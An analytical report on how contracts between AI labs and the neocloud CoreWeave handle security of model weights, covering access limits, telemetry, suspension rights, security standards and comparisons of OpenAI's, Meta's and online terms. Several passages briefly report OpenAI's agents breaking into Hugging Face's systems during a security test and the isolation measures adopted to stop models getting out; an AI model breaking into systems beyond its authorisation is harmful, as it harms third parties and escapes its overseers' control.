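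Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that has another company process personal data for it must bind that company by contract, and the processor must bind its own subcontractors to the same data protection duties. That is probably one reason why OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave has an exhibit on data processing. Users' conversations must therefore be covered by written terms at every level of subcontracting, but no similar legal requirement applies to model weights.

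New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also address frontier AI. OpenAI presents its framework as meeting the baseline of "various frontier AI laws", but it names only California's law and the EU code. The framework therefore isn't evidence that the New York or Illinois measure applies to compute suppliers or requires particular contract terms.

Even if no rule explicitly requires a lab to pass its security obligations on to its suppliers, it has legal reasons to do so by contract. If a landlord stops checking badges, the lab's published statements about its hosting infrastructure may no longer be true. The lab also has to report certain incidents to the authorities by a deadline, and it may not know that an intruder has entered a server hall until the neocloud tells it. OpenAI's framework lists staff, users, regulators and the press among those who might alert it to a safety incident,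 but not compute suppliers, though its separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents may cover them.

### The security rules for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was introducing stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for weights, and pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The controls were mainly for OpenAI's own research systems.

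OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company tightened its security after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test a few weeks earlier. OpenAI paused work in its "research clusters" that let models run code or use tools with internet access. It now required stronger isolation for model-written code and had redesigned its networks so that one compromised program could not open a path to the internet by itself. A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to systems that met the new rules. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until it complied, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked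 startup*.

OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, and four days later it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The *Safety overview* it published with the model lists checkpoint encryption among its precautions. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a lab saves during training, so a stolen checkpoint can be almost as useful as the finished model.

None of these announcements says who owned the clusters. The rules probably applied to rented ones, because OpenAI required the strictest safeguards for any workload involving Astra and announced no exception for other companies' machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also described "network and cloud perimeters" that cut an entire cluster off from the internet. The word "cloud" suggests rented capacity but doesn't establish it, because a company can run cloud software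 on its own servers. There is no public evidence that Astra ran on CoreWeave's machines, or that OpenAI asked CoreWeave for anything new because of Astra.

On a bare metal cluster, OpenAI could have met most of the rules without asking the neocloud, by adding virtual machines, isolating programs and encrypting files itself. Cutting off the whole cluster is harder, because the neocloud normally repairs servers remotely and would have to change how it works.

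Most of the August rules are also meant to stop a model from getting out, which is a different danger from the one a supplier poses. Isolating the model's code doesn't stop a technician from removing a drive. Encrypting checkpoints helps against both dangers, as long as the technician's employer can't get the keys. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists weight security next to model isolation, in an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. A lab can therefore greatly tighten security after an incident with its own models without changing its hosting contracts.

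On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and used part of the delay to set up new computing systems that would better protect weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The article does not give the systems' location or owner. If any are in rented buildings, Anthropic had to agree at least some of their specifications with a supplier.

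### Reasons to settle for less

Competition gives a lab a reason to accept a cluster's existing security, since it may lose its lead while negotiating for more. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has also loosened the promise that would have forced it to wait. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. After the February 2026 rewrite, it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic clarified in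 April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it delayed training. But being free to pause is less useful in a negotiation than being required to. Under the old policy, Anthropic could tell a supplier that it was not allowed to start work without better security, whereas now the supplier can answer that the delay is Anthropic's choice.

The cost of security is a weaker explanation, at least for the largest labs. OpenAI estimates that its new model monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. On a cluster costing $46 million a week, the average for OpenAI's March 2025 order, monitoring would cost about $9 million a week if all the work needed it. In 11 weeks, that would equal the cost of the hypothetical $100 million upgrade to a site's security. A company willing to spend that much on monitoring its models could afford the upgrade,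 though it may doubt that the upgrade would reduce risk by as much.

A lab can also reasonably stay with certified industry practice. Many break-ins exploit ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and the usual frameworks address those. The frameworks also work well along a chain of companies, because each company can show the next a report that the recipient's lawyers and auditors already understand. OpenAI, for example, aligns its own program with ISO 27001 and has SOC 2 audits, and CoreWeave asks its landlords to follow the same two frameworks. A special rule for one lab's hall, by contrast, may depend on guards who have never had to follow it.

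That case is strongest against attackers at the lower end of RAND's scale. It hardly applies to a state that recruits a technician or tampers with a server before delivery. OpenAI itself has argued for going further. Its earlier post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, proposed six measures to add to existing good practice, including guaranteed isolation between customers, better physical security for data centers and audits designed for AI. OpenAI presented them as measures to develop with industry, researchers and governments. A neocloud has to provide them only if a customer's contract requires them.

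## What security terms did OpenAI get from CoreWeave?

OpenAI got firm limits on what CoreWeave may do with OpenAI's data and on when CoreWeave may change or interrupt the service. It also got a minimum level of security, but most of the details are secret. If OpenAI wants stricter security, it has to request it, pay the cost plus a margin, and get CoreWeave to sign. These terms come from the "Master Services Agreement - Bare Metal Environment" of May 2025, which CoreWeave filed with the SEC that September.

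### Which orders the agreement covers

The master services agreement of March 2025 was still in force at the end of that year, at least for one order, although the May agreement replaces all earlier agreements "concerning its subject matter". This is shown in the papers for a $2.6 billion bank loan that CoreWeave raised in July 2025 to buy equipment for serving OpenAI. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), agreed with its lenders and dated 31 December 2025, defines the customer contract as the March agreement together with an order called Phoenix 1. It also provides for later OpenAI orders under the same agreement.

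Phoenix 1 is order form number 1 under the March agreement, so it is probably some or all of the $11.9 billion purchase from that month. The companies may have meant the May clause to replace earlier terms only for new orders. They also amended the March agreement at some point and could have copied the May security terms into it, but the loan papers don't make clear whether they did so.

CoreWeave (2025) told the SEC that the September order came under the May agreement. The order for up to $4 billion, which OpenAI will pay for through 2029 according to Fortune, also dates from May, which suggests a link to the agreement but doesn't prove one.

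| Order | Maximum value | Payments run to | Master agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $11.9 billion | October 2030 | March, at least for Phoenix 1 |
| May 2025 | $4 billion | 2029 | Unclear, possibly May |
| September 2025 | $6.5 billion | May 2031 | May |

The May agreement therefore covers at least 29% of the $22.4 billion total, and 47% if it also covers the May order. The September order is disproportionately important because CoreWeave (2025) announced it as capacity for training OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models", and a new model's weights first exist on the machines that train it.

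### Who secures what

The agreement makes OpenAI "solely responsible" for the Customer Environment, meaning whatever OpenAI installs or runs on the machines. CoreWeave is responsible for the CoreWeave Systems, the hardware and infrastructure that it and its subcontractors use to provide the service. Each company takes the lead in investigating break-ins on its own side and repairing the damage.

An attack can start in CoreWeave's systems and cause a loss in OpenAI's environment. For example, an intruder might alter a server's firmware and use it to read weights out of memory. Section 4(b) makes OpenAI responsible for securing its environment and data, except to the extent that CoreWeave or a subcontractor caused the incident by breaching the Security Standards, the minimum security the contract requires CoreWeave to maintain.

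The exception depends on whether CoreWeave broke a standard. If CoreWeave followed every standard and a skilled attacker still got in through equipment that OpenAI doesn't control, section 4(b) leaves the responsibility with OpenAI. The lower the standards are, the more of this risk OpenAI carries.

CoreWeave also warrants that it and its subcontractors will comply with the Security Standards for as long as the contract runs, but it disclaims any broader warranty that customer data will be secure. No provider could honestly guarantee that nobody will ever break in, but under these terms OpenAI can't cite a theft alone as proof that CoreWeave failed to comply with the standards.

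OpenAI's duties are fairly light. It must use "commercially reasonable and appropriate" safeguards to protect its passwords and keep unauthorized people out. It is also responsible for everything its staff, users and contractors do in its environment, and for anyone who gets in through its account, unless CoreWeave's breach of the standards caused it.

### What CoreWeave may read, record and keep

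The published text never mentions model weights, but it protects "Processed Customer Data", which covers any files or information that someone uploads, creates, changes or stores in OpenAI's environment. Weights are files, so a checkpoint should count as protected data once the training software writes it to disk.

Section 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting, using, sharing or disclosing this data. The only stated exception is legal compulsion, such as a subpoena or a binding demand from a regulator. Even then, CoreWeave must act on its lawyers' advice, tell OpenAI in writing beforehand and help it seek a protective order. The clause doesn't cover cases where a court forbids CoreWeave to tell OpenAI. Other parts of the agreement require notice only where the law permits it, and CoreWeave would presumably obey the court in these cases too.

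Section 4(a) is subject to CoreWeave's "rights and restrictions in Section 4(b)", but Section 4(b), which is unredacted, gives CoreWeave no right to open OpenAI's files. The reference may be left over from an earlier draft.

Section 3(c) also bars CoreWeave from trying to work out OpenAI's source code or algorithms, making derivative works from anything in OpenAI's environment, or passing copies to others without agreement. Training OpenAI's weights further would probably count as making a derivative work. The section has an exception for development work that both companies agree on, and CoreWeave redacted part of it.

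CoreWeave needs some rights over the data because its servers store and copy it. Section 4(d) grants CoreWeave a copyright licence to do this, but only to provide the service to OpenAI. The same section denies CoreWeave any right to go through the data to check whether the data is subject to special legal rules.

All these limits are promises, and CoreWeave keeps the physical means to break them. Section 4(a) gives OpenAI grounds for a claim if someone reads its data, but OpenAI has to rely on encryption to make the data hard to read.

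CoreWeave might also learn about OpenAI without opening its files, through telemetry, the measurements that servers and networks produce about how they are running. Section 4(i) lets CoreWeave collect only statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, capacity use and security events. These statistics must not contain OpenAI's data or confidential information, or be enough to reveal them.

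That last condition may be stricter than it looks. A detailed record of capacity use could show when OpenAI started a training run, how many GPUs it used and whether it stopped early, all of which a competitor would like to know. If OpenAI treats the size of its next run as confidential, CoreWeave could violate section 4(i) by logging capacity use, even though capacity use is on the permitted list. CoreWeave could reply that it needs the figures to send correct bills and find faulty servers. The published text gives no rule on how detailed the records may be.

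Limits on telemetry also make it harder for CoreWeave to spot a theft. Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to monitor its systems for break-ins and suspicious activity. If someone copied a large model off the cluster over CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could record the unusual volume of traffic as a security event. But it could not see what the traffic contained, so it might not be able to tell a theft from OpenAI moving its own files to another site. OpenAI would have to check its own logs, so a quick call between the two security teams would be more useful than either company's monitoring alone.

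The agreement has very little on deletion. Section 4(f), a single sentence, requires CoreWeave to apply a "zero retention policy" in accordance with the Security Standards and subject to the law. The published text doesn't specify when or how CoreWeave must delete data, or what happens to a failed drive that can't be erased normally. If the companies wrote these rules down, they are probably in Exhibit E, the unpublished security exhibit.

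Another clause gives OpenAI a little protection if CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI breached it. CoreWeave must then remove OpenAI's technology, settings and confidential information from the servers before selling the servers or passing them to another customer. Doing this properly would include wiping the network cards. The data-access ban, the restrictions on copying and the zero-retention duty continue after the contract ends.

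### When CoreWeave may change or stop the service

Under section 2(b), CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written consent to change any feature of the cluster that is a "Technical Specification." Each order form defines which features those are, so the public can't see the list.

The agreement lets CoreWeave replace parts with identical or similar ones without asking, as long as the swap doesn't delay delivery, change a Technical Specification or make the service worse. It names security among the things a swap must not harm. For example, CoreWeave could not replace a failed network card with a different model that has weaker protection against tampering, even if the order form never mentioned network cards.

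The weakness of Section 2(b) is that OpenAI might not find out when CoreWeave replaces a part with a similar one. The section requires consent for a change to a specification but has no visible requirement to tell OpenAI about a similar replacement. CoreWeave therefore judges first whether the new part is as secure as the old one. OpenAI can protect itself by listing the parts it cares about as Technical Specifications when it places the order.

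CoreWeave has few grounds for suspending the service. It may do so when a court, a law enforcement order or a regulator requires it, during outages planned with OpenAI, or when an event beyond its control, such as a natural disaster, makes the service impossible. After a warning, it may also suspend the service over unpaid bills that OpenAI doesn't dispute. In the first four situations, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately where the law allows, share what it knows about the cause and restore the service as quickly as it can. It must also help OpenAI challenge any law enforcement order that causes a suspension.

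The list does not include a suspected attack or a violation of CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. That is valuable to a lab, since the provider can't stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars just because its monitoring raised an alarm.

But it also removes an outside check on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though there is no public evidence that they ran on CoreWeave's machines. If agents on a CoreWeave cluster did something similar, CoreWeave could warn OpenAI, but under the published text it could not suspend the service without a legal order or a request from OpenAI. The victim would depend on OpenAI to react quickly.

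The Security Standards let OpenAI request a suspension, which would be useful if it found an intruder and wanted the machines off at once. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to pay for the idle time, because fees stop during a suspension "under this Section 2(d)", whereas a suspension at OpenAI's request comes under the Security Standards. The September order costs about $22 million a week if spread evenly from signing to May 2031, so having to pay could influence how long OpenAI is willing to keep a suspicious cluster switched off.

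Notice periods also limit urgent repairs. CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of ordinary planned maintenance and 24 hours' notice of critical maintenance. If it finds a serious firmware flaw on Monday morning, it generally can't take the servers down to fix it before Tuesday morning unless OpenAI agrees to go faster, which OpenAI would usually have good reason to do.

### How high the minimum standard is

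The Security Standards in Section 4(g) combine several requirements. CoreWeave must have "appropriate" administrative, physical and technical safeguards, at least as rigorous as those it uses for its own data and for other parties' data. It must follow the security program and minimum standards in Exhibit E. It must also keep meeting standards at least as rigorous as those from a recognized standards organization that apply to comparable commercial cloud companies. The section gives SOC 2 and ISO as examples.

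The comparison with other parties' data could be powerful. If another customer persuaded CoreWeave to encrypt its backups in a way that CoreWeave doesn't offer OpenAI, OpenAI could argue that its own data must now get safeguards at least as rigorous, without an extra fee. CoreWeave would probably answer that the comparison is with its general practice, not with upgrades that one customer has paid for. The wording supports either reading. To use the argument, OpenAI would also have to learn what the other customer got, and CoreWeave's customer contracts are confidential.

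Comparing CoreWeave with other commercial clouds is less useful to a frontier lab, because those clouds mostly hold ordinary business data and few of their customers expect a foreign intelligence service to target them specifically. RAND's security levels cover such attackers, but they are not a certification that cloud companies normally obtain. A lab that wants security level 4 on these machines has to negotiate for it, unless Exhibit E already requires it.

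However, the minimum can rise over time. OpenAI has to pay extra only for security stricter than the "then-current" standards. If CoreWeave improves its practices for everyone, OpenAI gets the improvement under the existing contract. If a recognized organization published a standard for AI clusters and comparable providers adopted it, CoreWeave would probably have to follow it too. Labs therefore have a reason to help write industry-wide standards, which could improve security at clusters they have already rented.

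OpenAI can make reasonable requests, with some notice, for information about the standards CoreWeave uses. The agreement also contemplates OpenAI testing CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses.

### How OpenAI would ask for more

Section 4(g) treats a request for stricter security as a request for a new feature, which section 2(b) governs. For example, suppose OpenAI rents machines under the May agreement and asks CoreWeave to shred every failed storage drive from them on site within a day, and to send OpenAI each drive's serial number.

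The companies first have to establish whether CoreWeave already owes OpenAI on-site shredding of drives. If Exhibit E requires it, or if CoreWeave already does it for its own drives, OpenAI should not have to pay extra. If CoreWeave only erases drives before returning them to the manufacturer, and neither Exhibit E nor industry standards require more, OpenAI is asking for something new. CoreWeave has an advantage because it knows its own practices better than OpenAI does. It also has an interest in classifying as much as possible as a new feature.

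CoreWeave must then provide the feature unless it is "technologically or commercially impracticable", a phrase the published text doesn't define. High cost should be a weak excuse, since OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. For example, if the manufacturer refuses to replace a shredded drive under warranty, CoreWeave can charge OpenAI for a new one. CoreWeave would have a better case if the landlord banned shredding machines from the building, or if the work took technicians away from repairs that other customers were waiting for.

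Suppose shredding costs CoreWeave $4 million a year and it normally earns a 25% margin. OpenAI would pay $5 million a year, less than half a percent of the average yearly cost of the September order. Section 2(b) ties the margin to the way CoreWeave calculates fees for its other services, so CoreWeave isn't supposed to charge whatever it likes. This protects OpenAI once it has moved onto the cluster, when it can't easily leave and CoreWeave might otherwise ask for far more.

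CoreWeave has to provide the feature only once both companies have signed a "mutually agreeable" order form or an addendum to an existing one, so it could accept that shredding is practicable and still never sign. The companies could disagree about what counts as a cost, how long the work should take or who is liable if it goes wrong. The published text sets no deadline for answering a request or finishing the work.

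If CoreWeave refuses a request because it considers it impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, the two must meet within 10 days to "mutually agree to a reasonable alternative". For example, they might agree on shredding at a nearby warehouse, with a locked container for the journey. If they can't agree, the published text doesn't provide for arbitration, a decision by an outside expert, escalation to the chief executives or any other next step. The meeting rule also doesn't cover disputes about price or about whether the minimum standard already includes the request.

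The companies could have included a next step, as they did elsewhere in the agreement. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough to resell servers after a termination, the two chief executives must work out a solution. Section 2(b) may contain something similar, because it ends with a redacted passage. If it doesn't, OpenAI could sue in New York, as the agreement allows, and argue that shredding was practicable all along. But a lawsuit would take far too long for most security problems, and CoreWeave could respond that it never had to sign terms it found unacceptable.

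OpenAI's better options are probably commercial and technical. It could make its next order conditional on the change. It could also encrypt the drives and hold the keys, so that a failed drive would be useless to a thief even if nobody shredded it. Encryption is a good substitute for shredding, but OpenAI has no such substitute for a stronger door or a different way of updating firmware.

If CoreWeave does sign, the shredding rule prevails over every other contract document. The agreement automatically treats a material violation of an order form as a material breach, but doesn't do the same for Exhibit E. If the order form also lists shredding as a Technical Specification, CoreWeave can't drop or change it later without OpenAI's consent.

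### When the banks also have to agree

For Phoenix 1, a change to the OpenAI contract might also need a bank's approval. The amended loan bars the CoreWeave subsidiaries that borrowed the money from changing a "material project contract" in a way that is material and harmful to the lenders. If a change is material to the lenders but doesn't harm them, the subsidiaries need consent from a lead bank, Morgan Stanley or MUFG, if that bank still holds more than half of its original share of the loan. The bank can't refuse unreasonably. The OpenAI contract is almost certainly a material project contract, since its payments support the loan.

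A bank would care about security work that stopped the machines, but hardly about shredded drives. From February 2026, what the subsidiaries bill and receive under the OpenAI contract over three months must reach at least 85% of the forecast in the loan papers. About two weeks with all the machines idle and unpaid would use up the 15% margin. CoreWeave can cover a shortfall with its own money, though limits apply from late October 2026. It would rather avoid that, so it would have good reason to insist on doing major security work in stages, or to call a long shutdown commercially impracticable.

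These loan terms apply to the order under the March agreement. The September order may have different lenders and different conditions.

### What the redactions leave open

The published text shows only that Exhibit E describes a security program and minimum standards, and that the Security Standards, which include Exhibit E, cover data retention and suspension at OpenAI's request. Exhibit E could require guards with years of vetting or little more than a SOC 2 audit.

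Readers also can't tell from the omission alone whether the exhibit is weak or strong. CoreWeave marked the redacted passages as private and "not material", which in a securities filing means not important to investors. A security rule that mattered a great deal to OpenAI could still be immaterial to someone deciding whether to buy CoreWeave shares. OpenAI also had a say in what became public, because CoreWeave needed OpenAI's written consent to file the terms, though OpenAI could not unreasonably refuse.

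Judging by the redactions, OpenAI and CoreWeave probably have a further agreement, perhaps about joint development. In several places, a redaction stands next to "this Agreement" and "any Order Form", where the name of another document would fit. Two other redactions follow references to development work that the companies agree to do together. The further agreement could affect security. The testing clause, for example, mentions parts of CoreWeave's systems that follow specifications from OpenAI.

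Order forms are the largest source of uncertainty, because they override the published text. An order form could, for example, let CoreWeave collect more telemetry at a particular site or give it another reason to suspend the service. The terms of order forms are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the companies have changed the published terms this way. The companies may also have amended the agreement since May 2025.

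The SEC can find out what Exhibit E contains more easily than the public can, because CoreWeave agrees in the exhibit list of its annual report to give the SEC a copy of any omitted exhibit on request.

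## Do other customers get the same terms?

Terms vary widely between CoreWeave's customers. Meta's agreement, signed in December 2023, gives CoreWeave more freedom than OpenAI's does to suspend the service, look at the customer's information and refuse requests for better security. Meta got better terms than OpenAI on subcontractors, public statements after a break-in, and what happens if a competitor buys CoreWeave. Customers who sign up online get weaker terms than either company. Order size alone doesn't explain the differences between Meta's and OpenAI's terms, since Meta's September 2025 order under the 2023 agreement was worth more than twice OpenAI's order of the same month.

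### Where Meta got less than OpenAI

CoreWeave filed the Meta agreement with some passages redacted and without the text of its eight exhibits, one of which contains the security standards. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which customers accept when they open an account online, is a useful baseline. Several of its sentences reappear in both negotiated agreements, so it probably resembles the draft the lawyers started from.

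| Subject | Online terms, June 2022 | Meta, December 2023 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the service | At once if a customer with reserved machines seriously breaks the terms | At CoreWeave's discretion, for emergency maintenance or security | Only on listed grounds, which don't include a suspected attack |
| Requests for new features | No rule | CoreWeave "may choose" to provide them | CoreWeave must provide them unless impracticable, once both companies sign |
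| Changes | CoreWeave may rewrite the terms without notice | CoreWeave tries to give notice of changes to the service | OpenAI must consent to changes in listed specifications |
| Looking at the customer's information | When CoreWeave reasonably believes it necessary for security, support or several other purposes | For legal demands, security risks, technical problems and support | Only under legal compulsion |
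| Usage statistics | No rule | Any internal purpose, if they don't identify Meta | Only on CoreWeave's own performance |
| Deleting data | Within 180 days of a request | On request when the contract ends; deadline redacted | "Zero retention"; details unpublished |
| Subcontractors | No rule | Meta approves all of them | OpenAI approves those whose work is materially related to the service, except CoreWeave affiliates |
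| Public statements about a break-in | No rule | Meta's approval, unless the law requires a statement | No specific rule, only general confidentiality |
| A competitor buys CoreWeave | No rule | Meta may leave | No visible right to leave; a neighbouring passage is redacted |

(The online terms incorporate other policies, which may fill some of these gaps.)

Suppose CoreWeave finds an intruder's software on a storage system that several customers share. It could cut Meta off immediately without permission and, under their agreement, would owe Meta nothing. It would need OpenAI's permission to cut off OpenAI. OpenAI's clause is better for a lab in the middle of a training run, but Meta's may be better for other customers in the building, because CoreWeave can isolate a problem before it spreads. If every customer had OpenAI's clause, CoreWeave would often need one customer's consent to protect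 the others from it.

Meta's right to request better security is weak under the agreement. CoreWeave decides whether a request is feasible, and it can refuse even if it is. If it accepts, it may charge an additional fee, which the agreement doesn't tie to the cost of the work. So if Meta asked CoreWeave to shred failed drives on site, CoreWeave could refuse without giving a reason, or set any price. OpenAI could at least argue that shredding was practicable, insist on a meeting, and rely on a formula for the price.

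CoreWeave may also change or remove parts of Meta's service. It must make reasonable efforts to warn Meta, and to consult it before removing anything. A separate clause forbids CoreWeave from materially decreasing the security of the service during the contract. If CoreWeave installed better locks in 2025 and took them out in 2026, Meta could call that a decrease. But the promise covers the service as a whole, so CoreWeave could drop one control and argue that another made up for it.

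The clause on access to information is hard to read. It lets CoreWeave "access and disclose information to a governmental body" for four purposes, including answering support requests from Meta's users, which doesn't require involving a government. A similar list in the online terms lacks the words "to a governmental body", so Meta's lawyers probably added them to limit whom CoreWeave could tell, while leaving CoreWeave free to look at the information itself. Another clause bars CoreWeave from opening Meta's stored files except to provide the service or obey the law. An engineer hunting an intruder could plausibly claim to be providing the service. OpenAI's agreement has no exception of that kind.

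CoreWeave may also monitor how Meta uses the machines and keep the resulting statistics for its own purposes, provided they contain none of Meta's files and don't identify Meta. That condition might not protect Meta much at a site where it is by far the largest customer, since CoreWeave's staff could easily guess that statistics showing a three-month training run came from Meta.

### Where Meta got more

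CoreWeave can't subcontract any part of Meta's service without written approval, and each subcontractor must expressly accept the CoreWeave obligations that apply to its work. This second requirement, called a flow-down clause, could matter a lot to security if it covers the companies that repair servers or guard doors. It's unclear from the published text whether a landlord who supplies a building and its guards counts as a subcontractor. OpenAI also has a right to approve subcontractors, but it doesn't cover minor work or CoreWeave's own affiliates. In return, CoreWeave accepts responsibility for everything its subcontractors do for OpenAI, as if CoreWeave had done it itself.

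If a break-in affects Meta's data, CoreWeave may not make statements about it to the press, regulators, its own vendors or anyone else without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it. This gives Meta time to investigate and makes it less likely to first hear of the incident from the press. The restriction may hurt other labs, because CoreWeave might need Meta's approval before telling them how the attacker got in. OpenAI's agreement has no specific rule about such statements, but its confidentiality clauses would prevent CoreWeave from revealing many of the details.

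If a direct competitor of Meta buys CoreWeave, Meta may end the agreement after a notice period whose length CoreWeave redacted. This right would be valuable if, for example, Google bought CoreWeave and gained control of the machines that held Meta's unreleased models. Lenders dislike this kind of exit. OpenAI's agreement lets CoreWeave transfer the contract in a merger without OpenAI's consent. But the next sentence is redacted, and the one after it bars OpenAI from unreasonably withholding consent to a change of control. OpenAI may therefore have some protection that the public can't see.

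The main text of Meta's contract also has two terms that OpenAI's lacks. CoreWeave must run a network security program that includes encrypting stored data and data in transit. Meta may also cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if it reasonably concludes that CoreWeave has broken the agreement, or if CoreWeave doesn't cooperate with reasonable questions about its security practices. Meta would have to do this by encrypting or removing its files, since CoreWeave owns the machines. The clause doesn't mention fees, so Meta might still have to pay for the servers after removing its files.

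### The $14.2 billion order

In September 2025 Meta committed to pay CoreWeave up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031, or about $44 million a week if spread evenly. Meta made the commitment in an order form under their existing agreement, according to the annual report passages in *Wiki/Primary documents*, an online collection of excerpts from CoreWeave's filings. If CoreWeave suspended all of this capacity for a week and Meta had to keep paying, Meta would lose roughly the weekly amount, on top of any harm from the delay to its research.

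Companies sign master agreements in order to reuse them, so Meta's use of an old agreement for a new order doesn't show that it bargained badly. Nvidia did the same that month, when it agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. CoreWeave said that order was valued at $6.3 billion (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025), and Converge Digest reports that it came under a master agreement from April 2023.

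Meta's order form could have changed any of the security terms, because it prevails over everything else in the contract. Meta could have used it to require a day's warning before any suspension, or to keep CoreWeave's monitoring out of a particular hall. But CoreWeave doesn't appear to have published the form. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts that runs into 2026, includes several master services agreements but nothing titled as a customer's order form. A few entries have no descriptive title, so the list doesn't completely rule one out. Meta would need CoreWeave's permission to publish the form, because the 2023 agreement treats the terms of order forms as CoreWeave's confidential information.

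### What customers get without negotiating

The online terms let CoreWeave "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes it needs, including to enforce its own rules or protect its other customers. Meta's version drops "read", "preserve" and both of those purposes. It also requires CoreWeave to give notice before it accesses or discloses anything, where the law allows.

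OpenAI pushed further than Meta on another sentence. Under the online terms, CoreWeave has no obligation to examine a customer's data to see whether special legal rules apply to it. Meta accepted this sentence almost unchanged. OpenAI's agreement says that CoreWeave has no obligation "(or right)" to do so, which makes the sentence protect OpenAI as well as CoreWeave.

After an online customer's contract ends, CoreWeave may keep the customer's data for a recovery period of up to 30 days before it acts on a deletion request. It must carry out the request within 180 days. CoreWeave doesn't promise that the service will be secure, and refers customers to a datasheet for its security policies. A start-up that stored valuable model weights under these terms would depend on its own encryption to protect them.

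CoreWeave's weakest terms are for trials. CoreWeave may change, suspend or end a trial at any time, and the customer gets the service "as is". Meta's contract requires that usage statistics not identify the customer, but the trial terms don't. The trial terms apply even if another agreement says otherwise, so a lab with a good contract could still be on these weaker terms while it tests a new cluster. A dummy model would be sensible for such tests, and CoreWeave already forbids customers to use trials for live products.

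### The agreement in the share-sale papers

CoreWeave also published a customer agreement when it registered to sell shares in March 2025. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025), which lists the contracts in the filing of 3 March, shows one master services agreement but doesn't name the customer. The customer can't be OpenAI, which signed its first agreement with CoreWeave four days later. Microsoft is the most likely candidate, though this is an inference. CoreWeave says Microsoft was its largest customer in both 2023 and 2024, and a company that sells shares to the public has to file contracts on which its business substantially depends.

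This customer got better terms than Meta or OpenAI on claims that outsiders bring against it over a security incident. CoreWeave agreed to cover those claims except to the extent that the customer, its users or its representatives caused the incident, so CoreWeave would have to pay if nobody could establish how an intruder got in. OpenAI's equivalent clause applies only where CoreWeave broke the security standards, and Meta's doesn't cover security incidents. This customer's clause would help with claims from users whose conversations leaked, but not with the customer's own loss if someone copied its model weights.

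Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces a passage from what may be the same CoreWeave customer agreement, though the page doesn't name the customer or give a date. The passage lets CoreWeave open the customer's files when necessary to provide the service, as Meta's agreement does. If both fragments come from Microsoft's contract, Microsoft, which provided most of CoreWeave's revenue, had weaker protection for its files than OpenAI did.

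### When OpenAI writes the terms

OpenAI demands much more when it writes the contract. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets rules for companies that provide professional services to it or on its behalf. Nothing suggests that these rules apply to CoreWeave or other companies that rent machines to OpenAI, but they show what OpenAI asks for when the other side has less power to refuse.

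At least 15 days before work starts, the supplier must name everyone who will provide the services or have access to confidential data or systems. It must update the list within 24 hours of any change. People on the list may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees. The supplier must check their identities to a strict US government standard and search their criminal records for the past seven years, as far as the law allows. OpenAI may demand further checks.

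The supplier must report a security incident within 24 hours, and OpenAI controls what the supplier tells others about it, much as Meta does with CoreWeave. No other company may access OpenAI's systems or confidential data without OpenAI's prior approval, and any approved company must accept safeguards at least as protective as the supplier's. OpenAI or its auditor may inspect the supplier's records and buildings during the contract and for a year afterwards. If the supplier discovers that it has broken a rule, OpenAI must approve its plan to fix the problem.

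The supplier measures are a detailed security schedule, so their counterpart in the CoreWeave agreement is Exhibit E rather than the main text. Exhibit E could contain rules just as strict, so the main text alone doesn't show that OpenAI asked CoreWeave for far less. A better comparison is how OpenAI gets additional security measures. It can require extra checks on a consultant before granting access, but CoreWeave has to sign an order form for any additions, and OpenAI then pays the cost plus a margin.

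OpenAI can replace most consultants within weeks, but it might wait a year or more for another large cluster. Some of the rules would also cost CoreWeave much more than they cost a consultancy. CoreWeave serves nine of the ten leading model developers, so a ban on working for other labs at the same time would require a separate repair crew for OpenAI at any site where it and other developers rent machines. The supplier measures are therefore evidence that a customer's power depends on how easily it can go elsewhere and how much its demands cost the supplier. Both depend only partly on the customer's size.

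### Does size explain the differences?

The best evidence that larger customers get better terms is the difference between CoreWeave's online terms and its agreement with Meta. The two documents cover similar services and are only about 18 months apart, but Meta got a say over subcontractors, a promise that security wouldn't get materially worse and limits on what CoreWeave could read, none of which a customer paying by credit card gets. It is unknown how large a customer has to be before CoreWeave will negotiate.

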